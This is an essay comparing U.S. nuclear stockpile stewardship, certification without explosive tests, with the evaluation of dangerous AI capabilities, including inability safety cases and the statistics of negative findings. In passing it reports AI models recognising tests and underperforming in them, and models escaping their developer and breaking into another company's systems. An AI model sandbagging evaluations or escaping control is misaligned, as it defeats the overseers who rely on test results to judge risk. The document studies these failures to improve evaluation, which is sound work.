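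The argument about plutonium ageing has not ended either. In 2019 JASON urged the government to restart pit production as soon as it could, as a precaution, while scientists studied plutonium further. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to speed up that production.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

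In stewardship, maintaining an old warhead design is easier than fielding a new one without any explosive tests, which the government considered doing from 2004 to 2009.

Cold War designers had made warheads as light and powerful as they could, which left thin margins and sometimes meant using toxic materials or explosives that aged badly. Congress began the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme in 2004 to explore a new warhead that could be larger and heavier if that made it sturdier, safer and easier to build. NNSA thought this would address the worry about accumulating changes, because engineers would start again with more margin.

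But nobody had exploded the new design either, so the larger margin came with more uncertainty. Congress tried to limit that uncertainty by requiring any design to stay within parameters that past tests had validated. Los Alamos and Livermore then competed for the work, and in March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore, partly because its design was closer to tested designs. It was based on a warhead that Livermore had tested in the 1980s but that never entered service.

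Supporters could therefore say that the new warhead was not wholly untested. The physicist Sidney Drell and the diplomat James Goodby, however, wrote that it took "an extraordinary flight of imagination" to think such designs would be more reliable than an arsenal based on more than 1,000 tests. Other opponents suspected that the laboratories were looking for work, or feared that a new American warhead would make it harder to persuade other countries to do without. JASON's finding on pits, which NNSA published during the competition, also made the new warhead much less urgent.

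Congress asked JASON to review the certification plan, and the panel reported in 2007 that certification was "not yet assured". It called for more experiments and analysis on how the warhead might fail and how new manufacturing methods would affect its performance, and for substantial work on the physics of some of the new security features. JASON did not rule out certification without testing. Robinson (2008) drew a similar conclusion from long experience and told Congress that fielding a first-of-a-kind device without testing would be "the most stressful challenge".

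NNSA requested $89 million for the programme for fiscal year 2008. Congress provided nothing for it, and that year's defence act barred work beyond a study of design and cost. House appropriators wanted the administration to explain first what nuclear strategy the new warhead would serve. They also funded separate research on certification because of JASON's doubts. Congress refused the money again the next year, and President Obama called for the work to stop in his first budget.

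So the programme ended mainly for policy reasons, and nobody found out whether a new design could be certified from old data. The question has come up again with NNSA's newer warhead designs. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* notes that some analysts worry these designs could lead to demands for explosive tests. Acton thinks the United States could design new warheads using data from its past tests, leaving aside whether it should.

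### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Barker's story of the Polaris motor fits a broader argument by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they argued that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people acquire by working alongside others and cannot fully put into words. Designers told them that even with computer codes, someone had to judge whether a discrepancy between a calculation and a test was important, and that people learned this judgement from tests.

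If this is right, an archive of reports and data cannot preserve everything the testing generation knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent a good deal. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought even a test ban might cause some of this knowledge to be lost.

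Their evidence included the time other countries took to build a bomb after 1945. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American design, and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to build the industry that makes plutonium, which alone takes years.

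A better example came in the 2000s, when NNSA refurbished a submarine warhead and needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that the country had stopped making. GAO reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The new batches did not behave like the old ones. Scientists at Los Alamos eventually traced the problem to modern processing, which removed an impurity that the original process had depended on without anyone realising it.

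Fogbank supports both sides. The written record was inadequate, as the sociologists would predict. But chemical analysis helped where interviews with the original workers would not have, because those workers had not known about the impurity. Defenders of stewardship can fairly reply that better science sometimes replaces lost experience and even improves on it. The laboratories have also tried to pass on what experience they can by having veterans train younger designers.

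The argument also applies less to simple weapons than to advanced ones. Robinson pointed out that South Africa had built credible weapons without testing. American warheads are much more compact and leave less room for error, so they depend more on the judgement of experienced designers. A designer who was 35 at the last test in 1992 turned 69 in 2026, and nearly everyone now working on the weapons learned from simulations, non-nuclear experiments and older colleagues rather than nuclear tests.

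### The call for new tests

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not specify the kind of test. According to Acton, "testing" could mean the flight and component tests the United States already runs, a momentary chain reaction that releases less energy than an ounce of TNT, or a full underground explosion. The momentary chain reaction would go only slightly beyond the subcritical experiments the country already conducts.

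Three days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave it the mildest interpretation, calling the planned tests "system tests" and "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). But in March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, did not rule out full underground explosions, according to Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). That same week, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification that the weapons are safe and reliable.

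The officials responsible for the warheads have fairly consistently said they see no need to test them. *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* (Liang, 2025) reported that Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, told senators before his confirmation that he "would not advise testing" above the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. In May 2026 Wright testified that the laboratory directors had again certified the stockpile and that there was no technical need for a test, but that the president might want one for "other reasons". The Russian state news agency TASS quoted that testimony, and the American trade press reported the same. Williams added that the decision had geopolitical and political sides.

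Those reasons mostly concern other countries. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Officials estimated its yield at about 10 tons of TNT. China denies the charge, and Russia denies a similar one. In *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association, responds that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations do not show conclusively that the event was nuclear. Kimball also cites an internal NNSA planning document that calls for carrying out the president's directive before the end of 2028.

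The administration has continued to prepare for several outcomes. In August 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued that the suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing (Salem, 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). On 30 September, NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. On 9 October, in remarks published by the Arms Control Association as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Kimball still described renewed American testing as threatened but not decided.

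A quick test would be a poor way to settle the dispute about reliability. According to the trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare an underground test, or six to ten months for a simple one. A simple test could show the world that one warhead exploded, but it would give scientists much less data for checking their codes and no evidence about flaws in other warhead types.

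### Physics and policy

The two sides disagree partly about physics. They dispute how fast plutonium and explosives change, whether many small alterations can bring a warhead close to failure, and how well a computer code tuned to old tests can predict the behaviour of a part made in a new way. Experiments can narrow these disagreements, and since 1999 the results have mostly favoured the defenders. But non-nuclear experiments cannot rule out a shared flaw that appears only in a nuclear explosion, although they can provide evidence against one.

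How much confidence is enough is a policy question. Robinson told the Senate that whether the added risk was acceptable was a policy issue, to be weighed against the benefits of a test ban. Barker complained in 1999 that nobody had even decided who should judge how much confidence was enough. He wanted stewardship proven before the country relied on it, whereas the law on annual assessments calls for an official who wants a test to identify the problem that requires one. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about which side should have to prove its case.

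Those benefits depend on how other governments would respond. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests, Russia 715 and China 45. Acton argues that America's rivals would gain more from a new round because they have tested less and have more left to learn. A person can accept that argument and still doubt the warheads, as many of the senators who rejected the treaty apparently did. Wright held almost the reverse position in 2026, when he trusted the warheads but would not rule out a test.

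## How AI models differ from weapons as objects of testing

Even the sceptics of stockpile stewardship could draw on evidence from 1,054 nuclear test explosions. They knew how a warhead was supposed to work, and they agreed with the programme's defenders about what would count as failure. The designs in dispute had changed little since the 1980s, and several of the sceptics had spent their careers inside the weapons laboratories. An AI evaluator who wants to borrow the method usually has much less to work with, though how much depends on the kind of harm.

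### An archive of full tests

Weapons scientists can validate new designs by checking simulations against an archive of nuclear tests, as Physics Today's *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security* notes.

There is no such archive for the gravest AI harms. Without a record of people trying to make a biological weapon, some with a model and some without, nobody knows how well an exam score or a harmless laboratory exercise predicts the result. Even the safer tests can give conflicting results. CSIS reports that a frontier model made non-experts much better at writing a laboratory protocol, while a separate trial found no significant effect on whether people completed the laboratory work. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the point that current tests often fail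 to predict real-world performance.

Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because real ones leave logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face's systems, an unplanned test that no evaluator could lawfully have arranged. According to CSIS, Hugging Face then reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events. Such incidents are useful for validation, but the record they provide is biased toward successful attacks, because a failed AI attack may never be noticed. Weapons scientists, by contrast, kept records of their failed tests.

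### A theory that links the parts to the whole

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a blog post by a physicist whose former colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles, describes how engineers come to trust a machine that has to work. They know exactly what each part should do, and they use models to predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances of the parts. They check those models against tests that produce a lot of data instead of a simple pass or fail. Even then, hardly anyone counts on the machine before a realistic full-scale test. One exception is an instrument on the Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time it entered the sun's corona, where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

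Engineers specify a detonator's voltage, but AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it has learned. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that no theory predicts what breakthroughs 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer could make. They conclude, "Without trying ourselves it is not possible to know." All three work at or with Los Alamos, which certifies warheads without exploding them, so they are unlikely to think full tests are always necessary.

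A theory is most valuable when test conditions differ from real ones. In the discussion below the blog post, its author gives the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but fails in cold rain. Predicting that failure from the track data requires an understanding of tyres. Most AI evaluators have only the equivalent of the track data when they move from a safe task to a dangerous one.

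A good theory can make up for a lack of past test data. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* notes that the United States never tested the Hiroshima bomb before using it, and cites this as evidence that some new warhead designs could be certified without nuclear tests. The bomb was a simple design that its makers understood well. For most dangerous AI capabilities, evaluators have neither a good theory nor past test data.

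### A design that stays the same

Generous and colleagues say that even a modest modification to a warhead typically takes a decade. New AI models arrive every few months, and CSIS cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If certifying a model took two years, few people would still be using it by the time the certificate was ready.

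A model is in some ways easier to certify than a warhead. Its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not corrode, and a copy made in 2024 is identical today. Testers can also run it thousands of times without using it up. But its abilities can grow after testing. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that letting a reasoning model compute for longer before it answers can add capabilities without new training. Better tools and prompts have a similar effect.

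Other people can also alter the model. Klyman and Piliero (2024) observe in *AI and the A-bomb* that further training cheaply removes a model's guardrails, and that little can stop a model's spread once its developer has released it openly. The laboratories know what they are certifying because the armed forces have custody of every American warhead, but a certificate for an openly released model would have to cover versions that its developer has never seen.

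Unlike a detonator, an AI model can learn the test used to measure it, so the tests also go out of date. Axios reports that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, one possible reason is that companies have trained on it. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To make it responsibly, he would have had to buy details of those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

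### A measurable point of failure

Stewardship compares a weapon's expected performance with a known level below which it fails, such as the 100 volts that a detonator needs. For an AI model, CSIS describes a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, including money, skill, equipment and materials. AI may supply some of what they lack.

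On this account, a model has no single margin to measure. A model that explains a difficult laboratory technique might bring a well-equipped team to the threshold of dangerous capability but leave a beginner far below it. The evaluator therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of user and each setting. Many of the quantities in those estimates, such as how easily a criminal could obtain equipment, have nothing to do with the model.

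The margin also depends on how often someone can try. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents can generate and check a thousand new ideas for a code-breaking algorithm in a few minutes, for a few hundred dollars. Suppose a model succeeds at some task once in 1,000 independent attempts. An evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who can make 10,000 attempts and easily tell which one worked is almost certain to succeed. This model would probably score zero on an honest test, but saying that it "cannot" do the task would be misleading.

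Government officials decided how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was acceptable and wrote down a figure, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own capability thresholds. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that, without agreed thresholds, companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions about risk that belong to the democratic process. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in OpenAI's published plan for regulation. The plan covers federal law overriding state law in detail, but gives far less detail on how to measure capabilities, where to set thresholds or who should carry out the assessments.

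### Reviewers with full access

A rival weapons laboratory can obtain a warhead's inspection and test data and redo the calculations. This works partly because the laboratories serve the same government. AI models belong to competing companies, so a comparable review would require a company to show its most valuable asset to a competitor.

Government testers are the obvious substitute. UK AISI argues that independent evaluators have no conflict of interest, even over which risks to look for, and may find capabilities that a developer missed. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that leading American companies agreed in May 2026 to submit models before release for tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The government did not disclose the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether its testers would see versions with the refusals removed, training records, or only the finished product.

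More access also makes it harder to protect secrets. Daley, who writes about monitoring the computers that train AI, argues that the inspection that gives one side assurance also exposes the other side's secrets. Similarly, anyone who learns enough to judge what a model can do will probably learn something about how the company made it.

One advantage of AI models is that anyone with an account can test a released model and publish the results, whereas only a small group of people with security clearances can examine a warhead.

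### What evaluators can still borrow

Stewardship is still useful as an example. The National Academies saw comparing margins with uncertainties as a way to organise partial evidence. AI evaluators also have a mixture of evidence, none of it sufficient, and need a similar method.

Other industries rely on partial evidence too. In *Testbed evals*, Clymer notes that aerospace engineers test rocket parts in pressure chambers and on shaking rigs because launching a rocket is expensive. Clymer suggests that AI developers likewise test their safety techniques on problems that resemble the dangerous one but are easier to grade. To help validate such tests, a reader of the post suggested having a large group carry out a safe laboratory procedure while a small, screened and supervised group carried out a more dangerous one of similar difficulty. This would give the safe procedure at least one real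 comparison, although the law would rule out such a comparison for an actual weapon.

Evaluators can also borrow the practice of quantifying doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a framework called Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument (an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous) about cyber misuse. It expresses belief in the argument's main claim as a probability, so developers can see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. The probability will still depend heavily on judgement, as many of the uncertainties in stewardship do, but a reviewer can dispute a stated 90% more easily than the word "unlikely".

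Officials can certify the absence of an effect, as they did with one-point safety, where the effect was a nuclear yield from an accident. This is the best precedent for an inability argument. But the engineers knew which effect they had to exclude and could change the weapon's design until they had excluded it. A model's inability to do something is usually something testers found rather than something anyone designed.

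### The reversal of purpose

Apart from one-point safety, stewardship exists mostly to show that a weapon will work. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, from the Livermore laboratory, describes the method used there as mainly a physics assessment of the margin against "not achieving the designed nuclear performance". An AI evaluator usually hopes to show that a model cannot do something, so a cautious evaluator errs toward overestimating the model's capability, whereas a cautious weapons assessor errs toward underestimating the weapon's performance.

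An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and tests put the chance of success at each step at 95%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 90% to 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
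| 99% | 90% |

Suppose the estimated chance of completing a task ranges from 35% to 90%. If the task is a weapon's firing sequence, a cautious scientist plans for 35%, because the concern is that the weapon will fail. But a cautious evaluator plans for 90% when the task is a cyberattack by an AI model, since the concern is then that the attack will succeed. An evaluator who used the low estimate, as the weapons scientist does, would understate the danger by more than half.

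Careless testing can make a working warhead part appear to fail, and it can make a capable AI model appear to fail at a dangerous task. Engineers will investigate the part, which takes time and money, but a company may release the model. A weapons laboratory therefore has to make the part work to get a favorable result, whereas an AI developer can get one by putting less effort into the test. This seems to me the most important difference between the fields, because a weak test serves an AI company's commercial interest.

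Unlike weapon components, recent AI models often recognise tests and can perform below their ability in them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists such changes of behaviour among the new challenges for safety testing.

Developers relied on low scores anyway, reasoning that a model that fails a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls this "safety-through-incompetence" and warns that the argument might soon stop holding. Once a model passes the quiz, its developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse. Evidence that safeguards work is more like evidence that a warhead works, so it is again cautious to assume the worst about how well they perform.

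### The nuclear analogy in print

Hardly anyone has directly compared the nuclear test moratorium with AI evaluation. The comparison seems to originate with Ferres, in "From nuclear testing moratoriums to AI safety thresholds", the 30 October 2025 episode of *AI Stress Test*, a podcast about AI in business. The episode's written summary draws the limited parallel that people in both fields govern a powerful technology through "computational assessment rather than direct testing" when direct tests would be too risky. Ferres notes that AI developers had added safeguards without having shown that any of their models had crossed a danger threshold, because they could not rule it out.

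The second observation is good because it describes developers erring on the side of caution. The parallel between warhead stewardship and AI evaluation is looser. Ferres says stewardship relies on "simulations alone", but it also includes inspections and experiments with plutonium. AI evaluators mostly run real models on safer tasks, so "computational assessment" means something different for them. Ferres also states the main objection to the parallel, contrasting the "frozen-in-time physics" of warheads with AI models that went from under 10% to 70% on complex software tasks in less than two years.

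Academic work that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history has mostly dealt with topics other than certifying weapons without tests. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 such works. They cover four areas: early attempts to control the bomb, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation, where the usual model is the nuclear power plant.

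Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons have mostly focused on treaties and export controls. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities. Firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, and no technical line separates a peaceful model from a harmful one the way bomb-grade enrichment distinguishes a weapons programme. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that the nuclear line was never so clear, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that AI has no counterpart to plutonium that a few states could control. McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that some people consider the whole comparison a distraction.

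AI has no equivalent of plutonium, which matters a great deal for a treaty but very little for a test. The AI Frontiers commentary also says that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This difference does matter for testing, because the calculations used in stewardship suit processes that either work or fail. They are less helpful where every improvement makes harm slightly easier.

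Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even if the two cases are not similar. It can supply concepts, make bold policies thinkable, and show what will not work for AI. This defense is convincing for policy but less so for a certification method. People who borrow such a method want to rely on its results, so the two cases must be alike in the ways that produced those results.

Daley's comparison may be the most useful for evaluators, although it concerns monitoring training runs, not testing capabilities. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government chose its number by a political, not scientific, judgement about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground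 tests. "We will not prove the negative," Daley writes of AI. He recommends shared technical trials before governments settle their positions, so that they at least argue over the same measured uncertainty.

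## What a model's failure on a test can establish

An AI developer who calls a model safe because it failed a test is trying to prove a negative. Success is easier to interpret, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whereas one that fails may lack the skill, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests that his team developed at Anthropic, Duvenaud says that a model not being dangerous under a wide variety of conditions is "a really hard claim to support".

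*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether evaluators have brought out a model's best performance. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The whole gain came from better elicitation, so the original 5% had understated the model's ability by a factor of 20.

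Success has limits as evidence too. A model that breaks into a practice network may still fail against a real one with alert defenders. But the evaluator at least knows that the model can break into the practice network, while concluding from a failure that it can't requires further assumptions.

### The inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe, and compare them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be in jail, might be honest, or might have the head of a security firm vouching that the diamond is safe. The inability argument is the remaining one, in which the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. It has to hold even if the developer releases the model openly and removes every restriction. The argument has six claims:

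1. A red team, meaning experts who play the attacker, has identified the strategies by which people or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, for example on records of people doing the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at those tasks.
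5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however anyone modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the model's users and with the model itself.

Evaluators can observe only the third claim directly. They have to argue for the others, and each can be false while the third is true.

The fourth claim fails if the model could do the task in a way the human examples don't show, or if the examples are too few or too similar. The training process may also work poorly, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the ordinary failures as the bigger worry, such as a model that does better with strategies no human would use than by copying people. Clymer and colleagues say the assumptions behind using fine-tuning to find hidden abilities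 are not well understood.

The fifth claim is that the model will remain incapable over time. A model that cannot help with a biological weapon might learn the missing steps if its developer keeps training it on conversations with biology professors. Developers can't withdraw a model they have released openly, but they can retest one kept on their own secure servers and withdraw it if necessary, so the strength of this claim depends partly on their computer security.

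For the sixth claim, Redwood Research suggests comparing labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists likely to try, and each member is probably more skilled. The team isn't more capable than the whole community that improves openly released models, but it can read the same published research as the terrorists. This comparison is reasonable for amateurs but works much less well for governments, because they can also hire a team of that size.

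Because some of these claims will be slightly wrong, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety. Evaluators give the model progressively easier versions of the dangerous task until it succeeds at one. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the full task. Unlike a detonator's margin, which is measured in volts, this one has no agreed unit. An evaluator can say that a model is two tasks short of the dangerous one without knowing whether better tools would close that gap in a week.

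Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as strong and fairly easy to make, but only for weak models. A system that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In March 2024 they wrote that evaluations strongly suggested the systems of the time could not escape to an unmonitored server. Since the escape of OpenAI's models in 2026, developers of the most capable models can no longer assume that their models are unable to do this.

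### Coverage, proxies and elicitation

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what else must be true for a model's failure on the tests developers already run to show that it is safe. For existing models, the paper identifies three main assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately.

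How plausible these assumptions are depends on who would do the harm. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of the model than attackers could, and they can give themselves an advantage by testing a version that doesn't refuse while the public gets monitored access. If the worry is a model acting on its own, evaluators need to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and the model may find a route to harm that no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expertise might be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, but they see no clear way to justify them for autonomous models.

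A model's failure at a proxy task can rule out a dangerous capability only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise a model could fail the proxy and still do the dangerous task. Basic programming meets this condition fairly well as a proxy for writing a complicated program with a hidden back door, because a model that can't write simple code is very unlikely to write a complicated program like this.

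A model could fail one of Clymer and colleagues' illustrative proxy tasks and still have the capability the task is meant to test. To check whether a model could survive on the internet by earning money, an evaluator might ask it to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. A model that got stuck on the sign-up page could still make money some other way, such as fraud, so its failure would show only that it couldn't earn money through Mechanical Turk.

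A model's failure on a *rule-out test* suggests that a danger is absent, while success on a *rule-in test* suggests that it is present. The programming exercise is a good rule-out test but a useless rule-in test, since millions of harmless people can program. The easier a proxy is, the more confident evaluators can be that the dangerous task requires the skill it tests. But ordinary progress will also lead models to pass an easier proxy sooner, and a test can't rule anything out for a model that passes it.

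A model's failure on several necessary steps isn't always reassuring either. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also by Barnett and Thiergart, points out that a model which barely fails every part of a task might acquire the missing skill from material in its prompt.

### Forecasts about later models

Developers also use tests to decide whether it is safe to train the next model. They usually look for a *precursor capability*, a lesser ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and stop or add precautions when they find it. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach. Three are the same as for existing models (coverage, valid proxies and adequate elicitation), but they are less certain here because the next model doesn't exist yet.

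The other four concern the forecast. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability. The gap between them must be wide enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Evaluators must track everything that makes models better, including data, algorithms and computing power, and must be able to use this information to make an accurate prediction. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible if developers report honestly. They don't think anyone can currently show that the gap exists, because the same improvement in training might produce both abilities at once.

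Forecasters could earn trust through a record of correct predictions, as a weapons code does when it predicts a past explosion that wasn't used to tune it. But no such record existed in 2024, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one. Developers can't solve the problem by testing constantly, either. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that evaluations "can't be run constantly in practice" and adds that the thresholds themselves may be fairly abstract.

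### No successes in n trials

Suppose all these assumptions hold and the only remaining doubt is luck. A model fails n independent tasks out of n. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper limit is 26% after ten failures, 3% after a hundred, and 1% after 300. By the same arithmetic, showing that a nuclear weapon is one-point safe would take three million trials. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact expression for any confidence level, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal treatment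 to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the model's true success rate may well be zero. But the test has not excluded a rate of 1%, which can matter when there are many attempts. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, about ten should succeed.

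Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognize. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked. But a novice with 100 different sets of laboratory instructions, one of them correct, can't easily tell which it is, and trying each takes time and materials. So a 1% success rate is more worrying for cyberattacks than for biology.

### Why the bound covers only one pool of tasks

The formula assumes that evaluators draw their tasks at random from the pool they want to know about. A model that answers 60% of the questions on a cybersecurity exam will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. That rate may not hold for real attacks, because attackers don't choose their targets from the exam's question pool.

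An upper bound estimated from one kind of test may not hold for other kinds. Suppose evaluators test a model on 300 simulated networks, all built with the same software, and it fails every time. One real network in ten uses different software, and the model succeeds against half of those. Its success rate against real networks is then at least 5%, five times the 1% upper bound estimated from the tests. If the model kept failing, more tests on the same kind of network would push the bound even further below the true rate.

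Repeating tasks can lead evaluators to overestimate how much evidence they have. If they run 30 tasks ten times each, they have 300 results but may have as few as 30 independent ones, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a task tends to fail it every time. If the model fails every run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of tasks it can do is 1% with 300 independent results, but 9.5% with 30.

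*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves when results from one pool of tasks can carry over to others. The first case is a model's average performance in each of m settings. If the settings have nothing in common, evaluators can do little better than test each one separately, so 20 settings need about 20 times as many tests as one. If the settings overlap, evaluators can draw tasks from a single mixture and, for each setting, weight each result according to how common that task is there. The number of tests needed then depends mainly on how well the mixture covers all the settings, and grows only with the logarithm of m.

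That is encouraging, but it requires evaluators to know how common each task is in every setting. They might know this for exams in different subjects, but they mostly don't know it for the problems someone would meet while making a biological weapon.

Wu and colleagues' second case covers claims about every possible input, such as a claim that a model never makes a mistake. They prove that testing from the outside generally cannot establish such claims, because a model can behave identically on every input that evaluators try and differently on a few they don't. If an input consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and evaluators looking for 1,000 exceptions would need on the order of a billion tests. This is a worst case, and real models usually behave similarly on similar inputs. Even so, evaluators cannot claim that a model never makes a mistake unless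 they know something about how it works inside.

### Sample sizes for a negative finding

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed by the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) treats a claim of inability as a statistical test. The evaluator chooses a threshold rate p₀, runs n independent trials and counts k successes. The test places the burden of proof on the claim of safety by assuming at the start that the model's true success rate is at least p₀. The evaluator may call the capability absent only if k or fewer successes would be unlikely under that assumption.

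"Absent" here means rarer than p₀, which is weaker than its everyday meaning. The table gives the number of trials a standard binomial test of this kind needs at 95% confidence.

| Threshold rate p₀ | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

These are minimum numbers, and a model whose true success rate is below the threshold can still easily fail. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the true rate is 0.5% and the evaluator runs 299 trials. The model has only a 22% chance of producing no successes, which it must do to pass. A test with so little chance of reaching the right answer is *underpowered*. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a model lacked a capability were underpowered for the policy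 claims that accompanied them.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a way to reduce the number of trials, based on a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator keeps a running score and stops when it crosses a limit, instead of fixing the number of trials in advance. In a test comparing a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.1%, for example, each failure adds about 0.009 to the score and each success subtracts 2.3. With a 5% risk of error in either direction, the evaluator calls the capability absent at +2.94 and present at −2.94. If the model never succeeds, the test ends after 326 trials. If its true rate is 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 trials on average, compared with 628 for an equally reliable fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the method needs up to 40% fewer trials when the capability is truly absent. Evaluators must set the limits in advance,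 because if they can stop whenever the results look good, they will usually find a point at which to do so.

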